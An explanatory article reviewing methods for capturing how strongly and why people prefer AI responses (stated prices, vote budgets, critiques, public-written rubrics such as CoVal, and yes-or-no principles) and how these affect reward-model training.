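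In a simulation, an existing reward model supplied exact differences in value, and training on those differences raised the average reward by 50% more than training on ordinary labels. Real annotators cannot supply such exact numbers, so the 50% figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

The results with real prices and a full training run were much smaller.

| Measure | Ordinary labels | Prices |
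|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only where the improvement was one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only where the improvement was one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on a set of hard prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

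As the theory predicts, prices hardly changed how many pairs the model got right, but shifted its correct answers from style to substance. The evidence is weak, though, because both methods scored close to the 50% expected from guessing on the first measure, and the researchers gave no margins of error. Changing one training setting also moved the price-trained model's score on that measure between 34% and 65%, a far bigger effect than choosing between prices and ordinary labels. The gain of about 55% in the last row is from a very low base.

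### Hypothetical money and real wealth

The annotators named prices but paid nothing. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing earlier research in which real and hypothetical prices did not differ greatly, but in the baseball ticket experiment more people said yes when the vote was hypothetical. If annotators overstated every price by the same factor, training would be unaffected, because the researchers rescale the prices. A bias that varied with the subject would be a bigger problem. For example, an annotator might name a large sum for correcting medical advice because that seems the responsible answer, but give an honest price for better prose.

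Economists have designed real-money payment schemes in which people do best by stating what an option is truly worth to them. Suppose other people's stated prices favour option B over option A by $30 in total. A resident who wants A gets it if she states more than $30, and then pays exactly $30. If A is worth $50 to her, she gains $20 by being honest. If it is worth only $20, stating more than $30 would win her A but leave her $10 worse off. Casella and Sanchez note that such schemes are vulnerable to collusion and bankruptcy, and that they tie people's influence to their wealth.

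Hypothetical prices depend on wealth too, since $5 means less to a rich annotator than to a poor one. The rescaling described earlier removes the effect of wealth, along with any real difference in how much annotators care. An annotator who states $1, $1 and $10 for three improvements ends up with the same numbers as one who states 10 cents, 10 cents and $1, whether the second is poorer or less concerned. Each pair in the training data had only one annotator. If one annotator happened to get more medical questions and stated a wider range of prices, rescaling would make a dangerous error look less serious in her labels than in someone else's.

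Other features of the dataset make the prices harder to interpret. Some annotators gave multiples of a reference improvement worth 1 instead of sums of money, and the dataset combines both kinds of figure. On a separate set of pairs, the annotators agreed only about 67% of the time. They also earned bonuses for agreement, which gave them a reason to guess what the others would say. There were only five annotators, mostly students and freelancers, so the dataset cannot show how prices vary across the public.

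### Comparing the four methods

The table compares the methods as ways to find out how strongly people feel. The information figures are upper limits that real answers will not reach.

| Method | Information | Effort | Honesty | Comparing people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-point rating | 2.8 bits per issue | A quick answer to each item | Exaggerating is free | Assumes that points mean the same to everyone |
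| 100 credits for ten issues | About 35 bits in total | A video to watch, and more people drop out | Exaggerating uses up credits, but close contests attract extra votes | Gives everyone the same budget |
| One bonus vote for four issues | 2 bits, plus 4 for the regular votes | One extra choice | As with credits | Gives everyone the same bonus |
| Stated price | No fixed limit | About 6% to 10% longer than a simple choice | Exaggerating is free unless people really pay | Depends on wealth, or on rescaling |

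Ten seven-point ratings can carry 28 bits of information, so the credits can carry only modestly more. The main benefit of credits is that they make people weigh the issues against one another. For a public vote on several proposals, the bonus vote is easier to explain than credits and captured much of the same gain in the California simulations. A survey about a single policy can't use either method, because respondents have no other issue to spend their credits or votes on.

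AI developers can collect ratings or prices more easily, because annotators already judge pairs one at a time and have little strategic reason to exaggerate. The NVIDIA experiment suggests that even a three-step answer to "how much better?" can help a reward model if training uses it well. Prices could distinguish a dangerous error from a merely bad answer when annotators would rate the alternative to either one "much better", but there is little evidence so far that this improves a trained model.

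Whitfill and Slocum propose that future work combine the two ideas by asking for prices within a fixed budget. An annotator could then not call every improvement vital. But her prices would depend on the batch she received. If she had ten dangerous medical errors to correct, she would have to split among them the same budget that another annotator could spend on one.

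## Critiques, written reasons and rubrics

A rating, a vote budget or a price can show how much a person cares, but not what she cares about. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for comments on a short story. Response A is frank and brief, and response B is tactful and detailed. Dana picks A because it is frank, although she would have liked more detail. Emil picks A because it is brief, although he finds it rude. If each adds 3 points to A's score on the Bradley–Terry scale for the quality they like and subtracts 1 for the quality they dislike, both favour A by 2 points and would pick it 88% of the time.

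Suppose the next pair is a frank, detailed response, C, and a tactful, brief one, D. Dana favours C by 4 and Emil favours D by 4, so each picks the one they favour 98% of the time. Nobody could have predicted this split from Dana's and Emil's first answers, even if they knew how strongly both preferred A.

Real responses differ in far more than two ways. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that she chose it for its small classes rather than its place in the alphabet. The standard Bradley–Terry model treats both differences as equally plausible reasons. A stated reason narrows the possibilities, partly by showing what doesn't matter. In an example from *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, someone who says they prefer a mushroom for its colour and shape probably doesn't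 care about its weight.

### OpenAI's survey on how its models should behave

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person reviewed five to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might want different answers. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, three of which OpenAI had generated to represent different opinions, and explained their ranking in writing. They also rated ready-made criteria for a good response and could add their own.

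OpenAI compared these views with its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same responses by applying the document, which participants did not read. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

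The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of a document that leaves a lot open to interpretation. OpenAI acknowledges that it had trained the model on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced that reading. If the training made the model favour what people like, agreement with the document itself could be lower.

The rankings showed where people disagreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI tried two methods of using the written explanations to work out what to change. In the first, a reasoning model read the rankings and explanations, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that brought GPT-5 Thinking's rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a reasoning model then checked whether people's explanations supported or contradicted each one. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that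 people would want the AI to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but a researcher could not read the explanations of a million people.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. Reviewers also considered risks that participants could not see, such as whether a more permissive rule would make mass manipulation easier. The written reasons therefore gave OpenAI's staff ideas and evidence but did not decide the outcome. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. Participants had also judged each behaviour in isolation, for example considering erotica without weighing it against children's safety. The study looked for views that people shared and left their disagreements for later work.

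### CoVal: criteria that the public wrote

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the criteria from this survey into rubrics in *CoVal*. After ranking the four responses to a prompt, participants had rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. Positive ratings were for things a response should do and negative ratings for things it should avoid, and the size of the number showed how much the participant cared. Participants who wrote an extra criterion rated it too, but nobody else saw it.

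Language models first removed entries that were unclear, irrelevant or self-contradictory, such as a demand to be neutral and take a side. This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, an average of 15.4 per prompt. The full version of CoVal keeps them all, including criteria that conflict with one another. For the core version, a language model, with some human review, rewrote each criterion as something a response should satisfy and merged those with the same meaning. It then chose up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. About 95% of prompts ended up with four.

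One prompt comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. The full version has positive ratings for stating a clear moral objection and for keeping a neutral tone that doesn't scold. The core version includes neither, and its four criteria are to warn about the law, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women in leadership, and not encourage job ads aimed only at men.

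A rubric shows why one response scores higher than another. When a parent asked for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, a response from GPT-5 Thinking met all four core criteria and one from GPT-5 Chat met two. The Chat response did not encourage the parent to express unconditional love and did not include conversation starters with a short script. A reader who thinks an AI should not promote unconditional love as a norm can delete that criterion and score the responses again. The Thinking response then meets three of three criteria, and the Chat response meets two. With only a preference label, the reader could not remove one reason and keep the others.

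### How well the criteria predict choices

To test the rubrics, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people, 685 from the original survey and 297 new. Participants ranked three responses to each of 140 of the prompts: the crowd's original favourite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful. When two responses had different CoVal scores, an individual participant preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time.

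Guessing would be right half the time, but no score could be right every time, because people disagree. Hitzig and colleagues therefore compare the result with how often two participants choose the same winner. A score can exceed that rate by always identifying the majority's choice. If every pair of responses split people 70 to 30, such a score would be right 70% of the time, while two random participants would agree 58% of the time. If CoVal's participants agreed about 63% of the time, as Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers did, and every pair split them in the same proportion, such a score would be right about 75% of the time, well above what CoVal achieved.

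The scores were better at predicting the crowd's average ranking, because averaging cancels out many individual differences. With three pairs per prompt, the full version matched the crowd's order on 75% of pairs and the core version on 76%. The two versions agreed with each other on about 90% of pairs, so cutting the list to four criteria made little difference to this test.

But one of the three responses had been rewritten to do what the crowd asked for, so the test is good evidence that people like such changes but weaker evidence that the rubrics can rank ordinary responses. On the four responses from the original survey, the full and core versions matched the crowd's order for only 61% and 58% of pairs, although the participants had written their criteria after reading those responses. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two studies directly. The original responses varied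 more in score, which should have made them easier to rank. But fewer than 17 people on average judged each original prompt, so the crowd's ranking may have been unreliable.

### Critiques and edits

Developers can also train models on what people write about individual responses. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3*. Each response received critiques from three to five people, who usually wrote 50 to 250 words on how helpful it was and why. Other annotators then edited 14,461 of the responses to fix the problems the critiques described.

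Edits can supply an option that the original comparison lacked. In the earlier example of advice about a job abroad, an annotator could write that the chatbot should ask about the person's family, and an editor could add the question. In early rounds, however, many editors ignored the critiques and changed whatever they personally disliked. The researchers later used some of these edits as examples of what a model should avoid.

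The NVIDIA team trained one model to write critiques and another to revise responses. With a third model writing first drafts, the system scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts, in March 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 90.4. The system produced many drafts, critiques and revisions for each prompt, so it is unclear from the score how much the human critiques contributed.

### Right choices for the wrong reasons

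Some reward models write an assessment of both responses before they pick one. Developers usually train them by rewarding each pick that matches a human label. A model that guesses will be right half the time, so this training also rewards a lot of bad reasoning.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared models' assessments with the human critiques in HelpSteer3. Even when Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right response, its assessment was flawed 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small model trained for the task. In mathematics, models hardly ever reached a correct answer by invalid reasoning, because there are so many possible wrong answers. The exact percentages are uncertain because an AI model made these comparisons, and the researchers had checked its accuracy on only 49 examples.

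*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which someone asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. A human expert preferred response B because response A left out the game's name, used hashtags and went over 100 characters, but she criticized B for not mentioning playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 also chose B and gave three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini chose B too, but for its emoji, its clear labels and a heading that gave the length as under 100 characters, and it gave none of the expert's points. A developer who saw only the preference labels would have considered the two models equally good judges and missed the expert's criticism of B.

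Both teams, from Alibaba, changed the training so that a model earns the full reward only if it picks the right response and gives reasons that match a person's. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* adds a bonus to the reward for a correct choice when the model's main criticisms overlap enough with the human critique. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* splits each human explanation into separate points and matches each to at most one of the model's points, so that one vague remark cannot count several times. It then multiplies the score for reasons by the score for the choice. Rewarding reasons alone failed because the model began to pick winners that contradicted its own arguments.

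Training on labels alone made the reasons worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a model recovered 25% of the human points before training, 21% after training on labels, and 37% after training on labels and reasons together. Under label-only training, the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The two trained models earned almost the same reward for their choices during training, so a developer who tracked only that reward would not have noticed the difference in their reasons. In creative writing, the share of human points recovered rose only from 24% to 25% after training on labels and reasons, and fell to 17% after training on labels alone.

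### Tags and yes-or-no principles

Annotators can give reasons without writing them out. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), people watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot driving off-road, picked the better clip and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model learned to predict both the choices and the ticked reasons. A robot trained with it reached its goal without a collision in 73% of attempts, compared with 67% when the reward model had learned only from choices.

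The experiment used just 350 comparisons, and a much simpler change worked at least as well as adding reasons. Penalising the reward model for giving very large or rapidly changing rewards, without using any reasons, raised the robot's success rate to 75%. With more weight on the learned reward, the success rates were 65% with choices alone, 68% with reasons and 82% with the penalty. The reasons may therefore have helped partly by keeping the reward model from fitting its few examples too closely.

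In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) returned to yes-or-no questions but made them much more specific. They used a language model to turn the critiques in HelpSteer3 into judgements on named principles, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no", and the model had to quote the words that supported each judgement. Most human reviewers agreed with the result in 89% of the 126 examples checked. The researchers then trained a reward model to answer yes or no given a prompt, a response and a principle. Its score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no".

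Ten yes-or-no judgements carry up to ten times as much information as one preference label, and each names the quality it refers to. The question "which is better?" is therefore a bigger obstacle to recording reasons than the two-answer format, because it combines every quality in one answer. *RLBFF* prefers yes or no to a five-point scale because people find it hard to agree on the difference between a concise response and a very concise one. But the judgements do not show how much each quality matters. Dana and Emil would agree that response A is frank and brief, and a developer would still need to know which of those qualities each of them valued.

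The table compares reward models trained with reasons against models trained on labels alone.

| Use of reasons | Test of picking the better response | Labels alone | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for matching a human critique | Average of seven benchmarks | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| Reward for matching separate points | Average of RM-Bench and JudgeBench | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| Yes-or-no principles | RM-Bench | 78.5% | 83.6% |
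| Yes-or-no principles | JudgeBench | 68.9% | 76.3% |

The first row uses the mean of the seven published scores because the paper's printed average, 64.8%, does not match them. In the last two rows, only the *RLBFF* model was told which principle to apply to each type of question, which gave it an advantage over the ordinary reward model. When the researchers told it to apply the same principle, accuracy, to every question, it scored 81.9% and 70.9%. Its lead over the ordinary model fell from 5.1 points to 3.4 on the first benchmark and from 7.4 to 2.0 on the second, JudgeBench, so much of its advantage on JudgeBench came from knowing which standard to use.

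Reasons also improved the language models trained with these reward models. On a newer version of Arena Hard, a model scored 44.0 before training, 47.5 after training with the ordinary reward model and 55.6 with the *RLBFF* one. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, AI judges preferred the model trained with critiques in 52% of comparisons and the model trained on labels in 39%, with the rest tied. The model trained with critiques wrote shorter responses, so a preference for longer responses does not explain its lead.

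### Recovering reasons from existing labels

Most preference datasets don't include people's reasons for their choices, but researchers can look for patterns in the labels. An early method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), used language models to write principles that would explain a set of choices. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a more statistical approach and applied it to seven datasets.

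The researchers first converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one list from the other for every pair. A small neural network then learned to describe each difference using about four features from a set of 32. A language model read examples of each feature and gave it a name, such as "uses emojis". The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length. Predictions based on these few features improved on guessing by about two-thirds as much as a full reward model did.

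The datasets contained conflicting preferences. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in other datasets. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and many of the refused requests were harmful. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the clearest cases and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 9% to 46% (guessing would give 25%), and its other scores hardly changed. A developer who does this overrules the voters, but knows which of their preferences is being overruled.

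A pattern in the labels does not always show why annotators preferred one response to another. In one dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant answers, but a reward model could learn to score responses lower for mentioning sustainability even when it is relevant. The method has the same difficulty with Dana and Emil. Analysis of the labels cannot separate frankness from brevity if frank responses in the dataset are always brief, and the labels contain no information about frankness if every response is frank.

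Some annotators in one of the datasets had explained their choices. An AI judge found that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the features present in that pair, compared with 33.3% for features chosen at random. This is reasonable evidence that the method finds qualities people are aware of. However, about four in ten explanations matched none of the features, and the analysis cannot show that any feature caused a choice.

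### Whether people know their own reasons

Written reasons are valuable only if they reveal something true about the writer. The experiments with identical stockings and switched responses showed that people can give fluent explanations that could not have caused their choice. Psychologists call the failure to notice a switched response "choice blindness".

A better way to test a stated reason is to see whether it helps predict the person's next choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues did this in two preregistered experiments, in which 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 people chose films, making 20 choices each. A language model had identified ten qualities that might matter in each domain, such as tradition or privacy for the dilemmas and humour or suspense for the films. After each choice, some participants saw three reasons inferred by the system and could keep or remove each one. Others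 could adjust how much they liked each quality on a five-step scale.

For moral dilemmas, letting people keep or remove the system's reasons made it 4.5 percentage points better at predicting choices it had not seen. People's judgements about their own reasons therefore contained information that their choices lacked. For films, this had no detectable effect on accuracy, but people who had corrected the reasons clearly preferred the resulting description of their taste to one based on their choices alone. A person's approval of an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it is correct. The five-step scale improved predictions slightly, by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films.

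The reason someone gives for a choice can be a false explanation of that choice and still sincerely state how they think an AI should behave. For example, someone may rank a response first because it was shown on the left, then write that a chatbot should present both sides of an argument. That reason didn't produce the ranking, but it may describe exactly what they want from a chatbot. CoVal's criteria are therefore easier to defend as standards that people endorse than as the causes of their rankings, and a reward model trained to reproduce choices needs the causes.

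Suggestions can also influence which reasons people give. CoVal's participants saw six ready-made criteria and a space for their own, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that the criteria may have anchored the answers or distracted people from other concerns. The five-step scale in the film experiment started at the level the system had inferred, much like the Moral Machine's sliders. A developer could test for this influence by asking some people to write their reasons before they see any suggestions.

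### Whose reasons survive

Every method described above condenses a large amount of text, and unusual reasons are the easiest to lose. *RLBFF* started with 1.2 million judgements on principles and kept about 100,000. A judgement survived only if each of the other annotators had mentioned something similar about the same response. If Dana praises a response for being frank, Emil for being brief and a third person for its grammar, all three reasons disappear. The researchers wanted to remove subjective judgements and accepted that they would lose some good ones. They also tried looser and stricter filters, and the one they chose gave the best benchmark scores, but those benchmarks mostly test whether a response is correct, so they would not reveal the loss of a minority's values.

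HelpSteer3 likewise kept the three critiques whose overall verdicts were closest, because annotators who disagreed with everyone else tended to be mistaken. This rule is sensible for checking computer code, but it is riskier when only one annotator in five notices a dangerous drug dose, and it has no clear justification when people disagree about values.

CoVal's core version deliberately removes conflicts between criteria. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes a request to discuss the effects on gender equality and another to stick to economics without moral commentary. The core version keeps only the first. Hitzig and colleagues say that the core often reflects the dominant views among their participants, and they published the full version so that others could combine the criteria differently. An analysis of labels can also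 reveal a minority's preferences if the dataset identifies each annotator. Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of annotators in one dataset preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, although the group as a whole strongly preferred lists.

People who write well or write a lot have more influence over a rubric than people who don't. When CoVal's full version scores a response, it weights each criterion by its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a ready-made criterion an average of 5, its weight is 5 × 2, or 10. One person who writes her own criterion and rates it 10 gives it the same weight. Each prompt had about 17 participants but only about nine criteria beyond the six ready-made ones, so many people either wrote nothing or wrote something that the language models removed. Language matters too, since OpenAI's participants could explain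 themselves in their native language but had to read English, and HelpSteer3's annotators had to write in English even about responses in other languages.

### The cost of writing

The critiques in HelpSteer3 average 438 characters, or about 75 words. Typing one at 40 words a minute takes nearly two minutes, on top of reading the response and deciding what to say. With three critiques for each of the 81,642 responses, the typing alone would take more than 7,000 hours. Writing critiques may also improve the judgements, since *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* cites research suggesting that annotators who must give reasons evaluate responses more carefully.

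A developer can use a small number of human critiques to improve training on data that has only labels. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* trained an extra model to predict how well the reward model's assessment would match a human critique, and used those predictions where no critique existed. On similar data, this worked about as well as having human critiques for everything. The extra model had to keep learning as the reward model changed, or its predictions became less accurate. Adding a bonus for matching the critique only where one existed, and leaving the other data unchanged, gave worse results than ignoring the critiques altogether. The full method made each training step 17% to 26% slower.

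Ticking a reason on a list takes far less time than writing one, but someone has to draw up the list. An annotator whose reason is not on it is in the same position as a voter whose preferred option is not on the ballot.
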